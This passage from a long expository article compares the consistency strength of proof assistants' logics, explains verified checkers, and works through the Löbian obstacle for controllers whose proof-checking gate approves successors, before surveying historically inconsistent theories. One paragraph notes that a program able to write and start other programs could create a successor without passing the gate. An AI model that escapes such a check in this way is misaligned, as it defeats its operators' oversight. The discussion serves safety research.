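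Higher-order logic, the theory of HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, is weaker than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice (ZFC), which proves it consistent by constructing a model. The logic has a type of two truth values, an infinite type of individuals, and, for any two types, the type of functions between them. The model consists of a two-element set, the natural numbers, and all the sets of functions built from these in finitely many steps. These sets all lie inside a single set, V(ω+ω), which ZFC proves to exist. Bresolin and Mamino also mention a practical counterpart, a program by Krauss and Schropp that translates Isabelle/HOL proofs into Isabelle/ZF, which is based on set theory.

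Lean's theory is stronger than ZFC. If κ is an inaccessible cardinal, the sets built in fewer than κ stages satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC plus even one inaccessible proves that ZFC is consistent. Lean's theory with its standard axioms has the same consistency strength as ZFC plus, for every natural number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessibles. This is still modest by the standards of set theorists, who study far stronger axioms.

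*Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?*, a thread on the Coq forum, gives an upper limit on the assumptions needed to prove Rocq (formerly Coq) consistent. Lee and Werner built a model in set theory without the axiom of choice but with suitable large cardinals. Amin Timany's thesis uses choice at one point, to show that inductive types belong to the right universe, and he found it unclear how Lee and Werner had avoided it.

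Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that their car stays on the road. Agda descends from Martin-Löf type theory, which has no impredicative universe of propositions, meaning one in which a proposition may quantify over all propositions, including itself. *CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* (Carneiro 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that without such a universe these theories are far weaker than set theory. Agda adds features to this theory, so the comparison applies only to its core.

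| Theory | Proof assistants | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf type theory | core of Agda | far below ZF |
| Higher-order logic | HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | below ZFC |
| Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory | Isabelle/ZF | ZF; adding choice does not raise it |
| Inductive type theory with choice | Lean, and Rocq if one adds the axioms | ZFC plus n inaccessibles, for every n |

### How a translation transfers consistency

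The last row of the table is based on the translations by Werner and Carneiro from the previous section. Carneiro's model interprets types as sets and the proposition False as the empty set. One then checks, for each rule of the type theory, that the conclusion has an element if the premises do. A proof of False would then give an element of the empty set, which is a contradiction in set theory.

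In the other direction, Werner translates set theory into type theory by representing sets as trees, an idea of Peter Aczel's. The empty set is a root with no branches, and the set whose only element is the empty set is a root with one branch. Two trees represent the same set if they differ only in the order or repetition of branches, at any level. The axioms of set theory, translated into statements about these trees, can be proved in Lean, so a contradiction in set theory would give a proof of False in Lean.

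Werner's 1997 paper *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* shows that type theories and set theories interleave closely in logical strength. Modelling a type theory in set theory takes one inaccessible cardinal per universe, and a type theory with n + 1 universes and a choice axiom can encode ZFC with n inaccessibles.

Together, the two translations make evidence for the consistency of one theory count as evidence for the other, so it makes little sense to trust one and doubt the other. They do not prove either theory consistent outright. But a contradiction in Lean's theory would yield one in set theory with inaccessibles, where set theorists have had about a century to find it.

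### Does leaving out choice make the theory safer?

Choice has historically drawn more suspicion than any other axiom, so a cautious user may want to do without it. It seemed reasonable to expect that dropping it would considerably weaken a type theory like Lean's, because choice is used to obtain Replacement, the set-theoretic axiom that if a relation pairs every element x of a set with exactly one y, then those y's form a set. Building the tree that represents the new set requires a function that returns y for a given x. In Lean, one normally cannot extract y from a proof that it exists, but a choice operator makes this possible. Without Replacement, ZF reduces to Zermelo's older theory, which is much weaker.

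Contrary to that expectation, Carneiro showed in September 2026 that the type theory proves ZF consistent with excluded middle (every proposition is true or false) as its only assumption and two universes above the propositions. By Gödel's theorem, ZF therefore cannot prove this type theory consistent, with or without choice. A user who gives up choice but keeps excluded middle is not using a theory weaker than ZF.

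The proof uses an exception to the rule that programs cannot extract data from proofs of propositions. An element is accessible under a relation if everything below it is accessible, and a program can use a proof of accessibility to run a recursion that returns data of any type. Rocq's standard library uses this to search for a number that passes a decidable test. Given a proof that such a number exists, it tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the proof guarantees that the search ends. Carneiro extended this method to infinite ordinals, which measure how many stages it takes to build a set. His recursion constructs, as an actual tree, an ordinal that was previously only described in a proposition. Applied to the y's of a functional relation, the recursion gives a bound on the stages at which they appear, and a simpler axiom then collects them into a set. The method can fail only if some stage of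 the hierarchy is already a model of ZF, so a model exists either way.

Carneiro worked with Anthropic's Claude models, which proposed some of the main constructions and wrote most of the Lean code. He reports that several earlier arguments were wrong and that one gap came to light only during formalisation. The final proof has about 2,000 lines and uses no axioms. His claim about the theory's strength doesn't depend on its consistency, because the claim is that a certain derivation exists, which anyone can check. The derivation gives no reassurance about ZF itself, since an inconsistent theory would also prove Con(ZF).

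The result leaves open what happens without excluded middle. Lean's library derives that principle from choice and propositional extensionality, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. Choice alone is not enough, according to Park's *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which constructs a model where choice holds and excluded middle fails. So Lean without axioms does not prove excluded middle in general, and nobody knows whether it still proves Con(ZF). Carneiro also does not know how strong the theory is if accessibility proofs may be used for recursion only over types in the lowest universe, where most such recursions in ordinary mathematics and programming occur.

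### The theory on paper and the theory in Lean 4

Carneiro proved his consistency theorem in 2019 for the theory of Lean 3. Lean 4 is almost a complete rewrite, and its developers extended the kernel. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) writes that two of the extensions affect the theory significantly and that his soundness proof no longer applies directly.

One extension is nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another inductive type. An example is a tree whose nodes each carry a list of trees. Lean 3 simulated such types with simpler ones before they reached the kernel, while Lean 4's kernel accepts them as they are. The other extension is eta for structures, which makes a record identical to the one rebuilt from its fields, so a pair p is the same as (p.1, p.2). Users could always prove this equation, but the Lean 4 kernel now applies it without a proof. Blanqui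 and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, point out that one of the kernel's computation rules for records is valid because of eta, so eta would be hard to treat as optional.

Other papers do not address the difference. Bresolin and Mamino describe their theory as the one Lean 4 implements but follow Carneiro's 2019 formalisation, so their theorem about arithmetic strictly concerns the older theory. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), which formalises arguments from Spinoza, identifies Lean 4's theory with Carneiro's and calls its consistency relative to ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal "uncontroversial". The consistency claim is too optimistic for any version of Lean. Lean's theory proves that ZFC plus one inaccessible is consistent, so if Lean's theory is consistent, no elementary argument can derive its consistency from that of ZFC plus one inaccessible.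 Carneiro's theorem assumes n inaccessibles for every n.

The gap between Carneiro's theory and Lean has narrowed since 2024. Park cites the 2026 version of *Lean4Lean* for the fact that eta is provable in that theory. In a set-theoretic model, provable equality and the kernel's built-in equality both become ordinary equality of sets, so the model still works when the kernel applies eta automatically. The evidence is weaker for nested types. Lean reduces them to mutual types, which are defined in terms of one another, and Kaposi and von Raumer have reduced the finitary mutual types to a form that Carneiro's theory covers. Park, writing in October 2026, "expects" most of the rest to follow. Few specialists would doubt this, but it has not been proved.

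The 2019 proof also contains an error. To show that every expression has only one type, up to the kernel's notion of equality, Carneiro sorted derivations into numbered stages. The argument required that substituting a stage-j term into a stage-i derivation produce a derivation at the larger of stages i and j, but the result is at stage i + j. The consistency theorem still holds because the same work describes a second way to construct the model that avoids this step. A correctness proof for the type checker needs some form of the uniqueness claim, which Carneiro downgraded to a conjecture.

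Con-leche, an additional kernel for Lean, avoids much of this problem because its consistency proof covers whatever it accepts. The owner of a guarantee can check the proof with con-leche instead of waiting for a theorem about every feature of Lean 4.

### What verified checkers establish

Con-leche belongs to a line of work on proving theorems about proof checking itself. John Harrison began this work for higher-order logic in 2006, when he described the logic of HOL Light inside HOL Light. In ordinary HOL Light, he proved that the logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. After adding an axiom that asserts the existence of a very large type, he proved that the full original logic is consistent. In both cases, the theory used for the proof is stronger than the theory proved consistent, as Gödel's theorem requires.

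Harrison's model covered the inference rules but not the mechanism for definitions or the programming language around the kernel. In a 2012 discussion that Matthias Schmalz started on the Isabelle mailing list, Mark Adams remarked that Harrison's proof addressed only one class of weakness, and that he could still prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of code and leave no trace.

Ramana Kumar and colleagues later added definitions and verified an implementation of the kernel, assuming that a suitable set theory exists. Their work led to Candle, a version of HOL Light from 2022. Candle has been proved, down to its machine code, to export only theorems that are valid in higher-order logic. HOL4, another assistant for higher-order logic, checked the proof, so a user of Candle relies on HOL4, the set-theoretic assumption and the hardware, but no longer on a compiler.

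Milawa, which Jared Davis completed in 2009, appears to come closer to verifying itself. It starts from a small checker that accepts only primitive steps. That checker verifies a second one that accepts larger steps, which verifies a third, and so on. Each stage proves that any theorem with a proof in larger steps also has a proof in primitive ones. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because it does not show that the primitive steps are consistent. Myreen and Davis established their consistency from outside Milawa, with a soundness proof in HOL4 that also covers the program that runs Milawa.

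MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a type checker for Rocq, written and verified in Rocq. The proof assumes that every computation in Rocq's theory terminates. Rocq cannot prove this, because the theory's consistency would follow from it almost immediately. The proof therefore already assumes that the theory is consistent, and is useful because it shows that the checker follows the theory's rules. Carneiro notes that MetaRocq also took as an axiom the correctness of the test for whether recursive definitions terminate, a part of the kernel where soundness bugs have occurred. At the end of 2024, MetaRocq could not yet check Rocq's standard library.

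For Lean4Lean, Carneiro first wrote a complete checker, able to process all of Lean's mathematical library, and then began to prove it correct. Some computations in Lean's theory run forever, so the checker gives up after 1,000 nested calls. He aims to prove Lean's theory consistent relative to set theory with inaccessible cardinals. Nobody had yet formalised the soundness proof, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (January 2026). Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that the unfinished work has exposed one soundness bug, which the developers have fixed.

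These projects give strong evidence that a program follows its theory (premise 2 in the list for the cart). For the theory's consistency (premise 1), they provide relative proofs like Werner's, but with the details checked by machine. Such checking catches mistakes like the stage-counting error in Carneiro's 2019 argument.

### Evidence that is not proof

The chain of relative consistency proofs ends at a theory that people believe is consistent for other reasons. People believe this of set theory mainly because it describes a structure they think they understand. Sets form in stages, each from sets that appeared earlier, so no set of all sets ever forms, which blocks the best-known way of deriving a contradiction. Inaccessible cardinals extend the same picture to further stages. The picture is a good reason to believe in consistency for those who find it clear, but mathematicians have also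 found theories clear that turned out to be inconsistent.

Long use is another reason to believe these theories are consistent. In *Inconsistency of Inaccessibility*, a mailing-list post, Bauer (2011) observed that type theorists routinely use universes, their counterpart of inaccessible cardinals, and do not regard them as problematic. The strength of this evidence depends on how proofs use the theories. A typical verification proof needs one or two universes and uses them in ordinary ways, so a thousand such proofs test the strong axioms hardly more than one does. In the discussion that Schmalz started, Lawrence Paulson said that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. His experience is a sensible guide to where effort should go, but it is weaker evidence about consistency, because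 an undetected contradiction would spoil work without anyone noticing.

Deliberate attempts to find a contradiction are more informative. The AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 came from a search that could equally have succeeded by finding a flaw in Lean's theory, but it found a missing check in the kernel.

The most serious recent attempt to prove a foundation inconsistent came from Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton. Nelson had argued since the 1980s that nobody had fully justified the principle of induction. In his view, induction for arbitrary statements assumes that the natural numbers form a completed whole, because the statements may themselves refer to all numbers. In September 2011 he announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If correct, it would have shown that every theory in the ranking that contains Peano arithmetic, including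 higher-order logic, is inconsistent too. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error in Nelson's use of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest program that prints a given number. Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim within days.

One failed refutation is little evidence that arithmetic is consistent. It does not answer Nelson's philosophical objection, which he did not withdraw, and neither does Gentzen's proof, because it relies on more induction. But a sceptic could prove arithmetic inconsistent with a single finite derivation of 0 = 1. The people best placed to find one have tried, in Nelson's case for decades, and nobody has succeeded.

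## Systems that must trust their own verifier

Engineers often replace a deployed controller, for example after retraining its network. A program can make the replacement automatically if it first checks a proof that the new controller is safe. A proof about such a program requires more of its underlying theory than an ordinary guarantee does, because it must cover controllers that nobody has written yet.

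### Approving a successor

Suppose the cart's controller has two parts, a network that moves the cart and a gate that decides whether to replace the controller. Anyone may propose a complete new controller by submitting it with a proof, in a theory T, that it is safe. The gate checks the proof and installs the new controller if the proof is valid. A controller is "safe" if a cart starting anywhere on the track never leaves the track, either under that controller or under any later one that a gate installs.

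Someone now proposes controller B, which has a better network and an exact copy of the gate. While B's own network drives the cart, the bound on that network and the usual algebra keep the cart on the track. But B's gate may later install some controller C, and all that anyone can know about C in advance is that T proves it safe. The proof that B is safe therefore seems to need the following principle for every controller C:

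if T proves that C is safe, then C is safe.

A cleverer proof could not avoid the principle, because the principle follows from B's safety. If T proves that C is safe, someone can submit C with its proof as soon as B starts, and B will install it. So if B is safe, C must be safe too. This argument can be carried out in T, so if T proves that B is safe, T also proves the principle.

People who believe what T proves would accept the principle at once. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a program with a similar design. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests other actions. The program follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. The designers trust this program because T's theorems are true, and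 they would like it to be able to approve a successor for the same reason.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is impossible. His theorem applies to the same theories as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it holds for every statement A:

If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

A theory T can prove that its own proofs of a statement A are reliable only if it already proves A. This result, Löb's theorem, follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few steps.

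1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A".
2. Add the axiom not-A to T and call the result S. S proves that T does not prove A, since otherwise A would hold.
3. If S led to a contradiction, T would prove A by contradiction. S can reproduce this argument, so from step 2 it proves that S is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S is inconsistent. T therefore proves A.

In the gate example, let C be the controller whose network pushes outward, N(x) = 0.5x. If T proved the principle for this C, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that C is safe. But T also proves that C is unsafe, because the cart goes from 0.8 to 1.2 in still air, so T would be inconsistent.

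A gate that uses a consistent theory will therefore never install a successor with the same gate, however good the successor's network is. It can still install a controller that has no gate, because the proof then has no later controllers to cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 work on tiling agents, which are programs that build successors with the same relevant properties as themselves. The obstacle does not make the original controller dangerous. If T is consistent, everything the gate installs is safe, but T cannot prove this.

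### What "never" requires

The claim that a controller is safe is a universal statement, since any violation leaves a finite record of the proposals, the disturbances and the number of steps. The missing principle therefore requires only the added assumption that T is consistent. Let T₁ be T with this assumption, Con(T), as an axiom. Then T₁ proves the principle about T, because the earlier argument that a consistent theory proves only true universal statements can be formalized in T₁.

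T must be somewhat stronger than Robinson arithmetic for this, because it must prove in general that every finite calculation has a corresponding derivation. A controller whose gate accepts proofs in T₁ can therefore install B, whose gate accepts proofs in T.

Restricting the principle to universal statements does not allow T to prove it. "0 = 1" is trivially a universal statement, and the principle for "0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T), so the axiom must come from outside T.

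Adding that axiom can also produce a contradiction, even if the original theory is consistent. The theory U from the shutdown example is consistent, although it contains the false axiom "T is inconsistent". U includes everything in T, so it proves that U is inconsistent too, and adding the true axiom Con(U) produces a contradiction. The addition is safe if the original theory is 1-consistent, because then the theory does not prove the false statement that one of its derivations ends in 0 = 1.

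### A weaker theory for each generation

The step from T to T₁ can be repeated. Fallenstein and Soares describe a version, taken from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that covers all statements, not only universal ones. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. If ZFC plus one inaccessible cardinal is consistent, so are all these theories.

A controller that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements the controller uses ZFC, and the same argument cannot justify another. Starting with a higher Tₙ allows more replacements. A controller can even start with the union of all the theories Tₙ, which proves that each of them is reliable, so it can approve a successor that uses any Tₙ. But once it chooses n, the argument allows only n more replacements after that successor.

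Fallenstein and Soares also report an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the universal theorems of the next one are true. The numbering goes up instead of down, so a controller can justify any number of replacements. The drawback is that no theory in the sequence proves this about its own theorems, so every successor must use a different theory from its predecessor, and a controller cannot approve an exact copy of itself.

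The restriction to universal statements also prevents a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a program must eventually get a button pressed, and it accepts whatever a later version of itself proves. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is acceptable. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the program never presses the button.

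In an infinite sequence of controllers, a controller is not generally justified in accepting its successor's proof that a button will eventually be pressed, because that statement is existential. A deadline of ten steps makes the statement universal, and a controller that has waited nine steps cannot leave the button to its successor.

Goals that involve rewards over an unlimited future can often take universal form as well. Fallenstein and Soares weight the reward at each time t by a factor γₜ, where these factors have a finite sum. The program must show that a new action's total weighted reward is at least that of the default. This holds exactly when, for every pair of cut-off times, the new action's reward up to the first cut-off, plus the largest reward possible after it, is at least the default's reward up to the second. If all the quantities are computable fractions, a program can check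 each pair, so the comparison of the two infinite sums is a universal statement.

### Reflection in HOL

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a reflection principle in the proof assistant HOL4. Its program proves theorems of the form "if higher-order logic proves A, then A" for almost any statement A that a user supplies, including false ones. When A is false, the theorem implies that higher-order logic has no proof of A.

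The method uses an outer copy of the logic to reason about an inner copy, which is a formal object. By an earlier theorem, everything provable in the inner logic is true in all of its models. Fallenstein and Kumar build a particular model in which the inner numbers, functions and defined constants match the outer ones. Their program then works through the statement A from its smallest parts up and proves that A is true in this model exactly when A holds outside it.

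Building the model requires a type as large as an inaccessible cardinal, which the axioms of higher-order logic (HOL) do not supply. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that Kumar's earlier work assumed a model of set theory inside HOL, whereas the announced paper derives one from a simpler axiom. The assumption does not carry over to the inner logic. If proofs in the inner logic may assume n nested inaccessibles, the outer logic needs n + 1, so the strength again falls by one with each generation.

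To avoid running out, Fallenstein and Kumar count updates within the safety claim. Let Safe(t, v) mean that controller v, and any controllers that replace it, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean, roughly, that there are t nested inaccessibles. The gate demands a proof of this statement about each proposed controller v:

for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

- Suppose higher-order logic proves this statement about v. By their reflection theorem, L(t + 1) then implies Safe(t, v) for every t.
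- The present controller v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates exactly when every controller its gate might accept is safe for t updates. So L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).
- The designers prove Safe(0, v₀), the case with no updates, directly. Therefore L(t) implies Safe(t, v₀) for every t.

The last line is the condition the gate requires, with v₀ in place of v. A controller can therefore approve a successor that uses the same gate, and that successor can do the same. Each replacement uses up one inaccessible cardinal and leaves one fewer update to consider. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the logic proves only a conditional statement, not that v₀ is safe outright.

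To reach that conclusion, the designers must assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this assumption holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, which is inaccessible and has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. They say that assuming such a cardinal exists is much stronger than necessary, but not unusual in set theory. The construction suits claims that something never happens, because a system that stays safe through any number of updates never becomes unsafe. When they published it, they had not yet applied the method to a working self-modifying system.

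### Probabilities instead of proofs

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns a probability to every sentence in a theory's language instead of accepting sentences outright. The algorithm revises these probabilities at each time step as it receives more theorems. Its central condition is that, if the probabilities are treated as prices of bets, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

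The following results hold if T is consistent. On day n, a logical inductor assigns a probability to the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. This probability approaches 1 as n increases, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. T could prove each of these claims by exhaustive search, but the search might take far longer than n days. The probability of the unrestricted statement Con(T) converges to a value below 1, because T does not prove it. A logical inductor also learns to rely on its own later probabilities. In the long run, its current probability for a sentence, conditional on its probability for that sentence exceeding 0.9 on some future day, is about 0.9 or more.

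This gives a controller a reason to rely on its successor without a stronger theory, but the results hold only in the limit, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. A high probability that each controller is safe also does not guarantee that all of them are. If a gate installs 1,000 controllers in turn, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 63%.

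Probabilistic reasoning does not remove every problem of self-reference either. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not prove that such agents preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

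### A checker that never changes

An engineer may object that the gate need not be replaceable. Suppose the gate is fixed, and a proposal for the cart contains only a new network N and a proof that |N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.2 on the track. The designers prove once that the cart never leaves the track if every installed network satisfies this bound. Each later proof is about a single network and not its successors, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

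Fallenstein and Kumar make this point. If the replacement mechanism never changes, the designers need to establish only once that the checker is sound and that what its logic proves is true. For the cart's non-strict bound, it is enough that the logic is consistent. Designers can prove this consistency if the gate uses a weaker theory than they do. For example, ZFC proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true of the natural numbers. If the gate accepts only proofs in Peano arithmetic, designers working in ZFC can therefore prove that the cart stays on its track through any number of replacements.

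Keeping the proof-checking gate fixed is a complete answer to the Löbian obstacle when operators only retrain the controller's network, but not when the gate itself has to change. For example, Lean's kernel lacked a necessary check until July 2026, and a gate with a frozen copy of that kernel would have kept the fault. Operators may also want a faster checker or one for new hardware.

Milawa offers an intermediate solution for systems that replace their own checker. The old checker must accept a proof that the new one adds no theorems, so the theory does not have to prove its own soundness. But the new checker can never accept a theorem that the original theory cannot prove. The designers must also assume slightly more than consistency. The old checker verifies a claim of the form "for every new proof there is an old proof of the same theorem", so they must rely on the theory's 1-consistency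 unless the proof also limits the length of the old proofs.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies a similar rule to a programming language that can modify its own interpreter. Each modification needs a proof, checked by Lean, that existing programs keep their meaning. This gate accepts a change that lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3, but rejects one that would double every numerical result. The language has several levels, and a program can change the rules of one gate if the gate above it accepts the change. Lean's kernel remains outside all the levels, and Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

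A fixed gate also helps only if every replacement has to pass through it. Fallenstein and Soares consider systems that might move to a different architecture, such as one spread over many computers, where no single component corresponds to the old controller. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the environment it acts on, raises the same concern. The cart's controller can only move the cart, but a program that can write and start other programs could create a successor without submitting a proposal, and a proof about the gate would not cover that successor.

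Even if the gate is fixed and cannot be bypassed, safety depends on the consistency of its theory. An automatic search that submits proposals may try millions of derivations, and just one that uses a contradiction would be enough to install the outward-pushing network.

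## Theories that turned out to be inconsistent

Logicians and programmers have several times worked in theories that turned out to be inconsistent. In each case below, even a checker that followed the theory's rules correctly would have accepted a proof of a contradiction. Some of these theories had contradictory core rules. Others combined features that are harmless separately but contradictory together. Users have also made consistent theories inconsistent by adding axioms.

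### Contradictions in the core rules

Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* in 1893 to show that arithmetic follows from logic alone. His Basic Law V gives every condition an extension, roughly the collection of things that satisfy it, and two conditions have the same extension exactly when the same things satisfy both. In June 1902, while the second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the condition "is a collection that is not a member of itself". Let R be the extension of this condition. Then R is a member of itself exactly when it satisfies the condition, and so exactly when it is not a member of itself, which is a contradiction.

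Frege added an appendix with a weaker law, but Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that the weaker law is incompatible with there being two different objects. Ernst Zermelo's 1908 repair, which lets a condition select members only from an existing set, has lasted. Most of Frege's arithmetic survived too. He needed Basic Law V mainly to prove that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off. In the 1980s logicians showed that this principle is enough to derive the laws of arithmetic and is consistent if second-order arithmetic is. In Frege's system, a cart proof about fractional positions would have used Basic Law V only to derive this harmless principle.

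In 1932 Alonzo Church published a logic based on functions instead of collections. Any function could take any object, including itself, as its argument. Church hoped to avoid Russell's paradox by weakening the law of excluded middle. He revised the axioms in 1933 because they led to a contradiction. In 1935 his former students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that the revised logic was also inconsistent.

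Their proof was long, but in 1942 Haskell Curry found a short one for systems of this kind. Let A be any statement, and let r be the function that turns f into the statement "if f(f), then A". Applying r to itself gives a statement X = r(r), which is the same as "if X, then A".

1. Assume X. Since X is the statement "if X, then A", A follows.
2. Step 1 proves "if X, then A". That statement is X, so X holds without the assumption.
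3. From X and "if X, then A", A follows.

A could be the claim that the outward-pushing cart stays on its track. Church kept the part of his system that only describes and evaluates functions, now called the lambda calculus, and in 1936 he and Rosser proved it consistent. Kleene had developed much of arithmetic in the old logic, and his methods for calculating with numbers survived because they needed only the lambda calculus. In 1940 Church published a new logic in which every function has a type that limits its arguments, so no function can take itself as an argument. Higher-order logic, which Isabelle/HOL uses, comes from this work. The cart proof never applies a function to itself, so it fits within the typed logic.

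Per Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971, an ancestor of Agda, had a type of all types. An object's type is the kind of thing it is. For example, 3 is a number, and squaring is a function from numbers to numbers. Mathematicians want to make statements about all types, such as "for every type A, reversing a list of As twice gives back the same list", so types need a type too. The simplest choice is a single type, Type, that contains every type, including itself.

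An argument by Jean-Yves Girard from 1972 shows that this leads to a contradiction.

1. Consider orderings in which every descending chain ends, as it does for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With a type of all types, one can form a type W of all such orderings.
2. Call one ordering smaller than another if it fits inside the part of the other that lies below some element. Descending chains under this comparison also end, so W, ordered in this way, is itself one of the orderings in W.
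3. Every ordering in W is smaller than W. So W is smaller than itself, and W, W, W, … is a descending chain that never ends.

Martin-Löf replaced Type with a series of universes, each of which contains the types below it but not itself. The type W of orderings on types at one level then belongs to the next level up, so W does not belong to W. Coq keeps track of the levels but hides their numbers, so it displays Type as the type of Type and, as Chlipala notes in a textbook, appears to break this rule. Agda has an option that removes the levels, and according to its documentation, users can then encode Girard's paradox.

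Martin-Löf's original theory came with a proof that all its computations terminate, which would have implied consistency. The proof itself relied on a type of all types, so it failed along with the theory. A cart proof needs only numbers and functions between them, which belong to the lowest levels, so it would not have used a type that contains itself.

### Agda's sized types

Agda later added sized types, an optional feature whose rules were also contradictory. Agda accepts a recursive function only if it can establish that the function always terminates. Without this requirement, a function that calls itself forever could have any type, including the type of functions that return a proof of False. Sized types help establish termination by letting the user label data with sizes. Agda accepts a recursive call if the size decreases.

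Agda also has a size ∞, for data with no stated limit, and its rules treat ∞ as smaller than itself. A function can therefore call itself at size ∞ again and again, and Agda counts every call as a decrease.

Pitts (2020), in *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)*, confirmed that sized types made Agda inconsistent even under `--safe`, an option that should disable every feature that might lead to inconsistency. Later that year Danielsson (2020), in *nontermination and Sized types*, knew of nobody working on a fix and expected the developers to exclude sized types from `--safe` instead. They did so in version 2.6.2, which also turned sized types off by default. The release notes for that version cite four reports of soundness problems. However, Vezzosi (2020), in *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False*, traced one suspicious proof to Agda's test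 for cases that cannot occur, not to sized types.

The developers isolated the faulty feature without repairing it. A module marked `--safe` may import only safe modules, so anyone whose proofs used sizes had to rewrite them or give up the mark. The car proof in *Vehicle* uses induction over a list, which Agda can check without sizes. But until version 2.6.2, even a proof that never mentioned sizes was formally a proof in an inconsistent theory, unless its author had switched the feature off.

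### Safe features that clash

Isabelle/HOL lets users overload a constant by giving it separate definitions for different types. For example, + has one definition for whole numbers and another for real numbers. Users can also define a new type by selecting elements of an existing one. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2019) describes how a combination of these features produced a proof of False.

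1. Declare a constant c that can have a different value for each type, without defining any of its values yet.
2. Define a type τ whose elements are True and the truth value of c. If c is true, τ has one element. If c is false, τ has two.
3. Define the truth value of c as "τ does not have exactly one element".

The definitions of c and τ depend on each other. If c is true, τ has one element, so c is false. If c is false, τ has two elements, so c is true.

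Isabelle2005 accepted circular definitions of an overloaded constant c that implied c holds of a one-element list exactly when it does not. Steven Obua noticed this, and Makarius Wenzel added a check for circularity that has been in the kernel since Isabelle2007. The check tracked dependencies between constants but not those that passed through types. Kunčar and Popescu discovered this gap in 2014, and Isabelle2016 closed it, so the fault lasted at least eight years.

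The repair follows dependencies through types as well as constants, and rejects definitions that overlap or are circular. Forbidding types that depend on overloaded constants would have been simpler, but it would have ruled out useful types such as search trees, which keep their entries in the order given by the overloaded constant ≤. Kunčar and Popescu proved that definitions that pass the repaired check cannot introduce a contradiction. TU Munich's *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* provides the repair as a patch for Isabelle2014, with a file that proves False before the patch and fails after it. Kunčar and Popescu later proved that one can eliminate all such definitions from a proof and obtain a proof in plain higher-order logic, so an old development that passes the stricter check keeps its theorems.

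A cart proof in Isabelle would have used both features, because Isabelle introduces the real numbers as a new type and then overloads +, · and ≤ for them. These definitions are not circular, so the repaired system also accepts them.

During a mailing-list argument about the paper, Makarius Wenzel remarked that users of Coq (now Rocq) routinely discussed genuine logical breakdowns without much excitement. One such breakdown, from December 2013, involved propositional extensionality, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. The axiom holds if one interprets propositions as truth values, as set theorists do. Roux (2014), in *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, called it very disturbing that Coq did not allow this interpretation.

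The axiom conflicted with Coq's termination check, which requires each recursive call to receive a part of the original data. In the same discussion, Maxime Dénès wrote an Agda version of the contradiction that shows how the conflict arises.

1. Define a type Box. Each element of Box is a wrapper around a function from an empty type to Box.
2. An empty type has no elements, so such a function never has to return anything. There is only one, and Box therefore has only one element too.
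3. Assume that Box is equal to the type of these functions. In Coq, one can make Box a proposition, and the equality then follows from propositional extensionality because both sides are provable.
4. Define a function, loop, that removes the wrapper from a box and calls itself on the contents. The contents are part of the box, so the termination check accepts the call.

The contents are also a box by the equality in step 3, and there is only one box. So `loop` calls itself on that same box forever, and its return type can be `False`.

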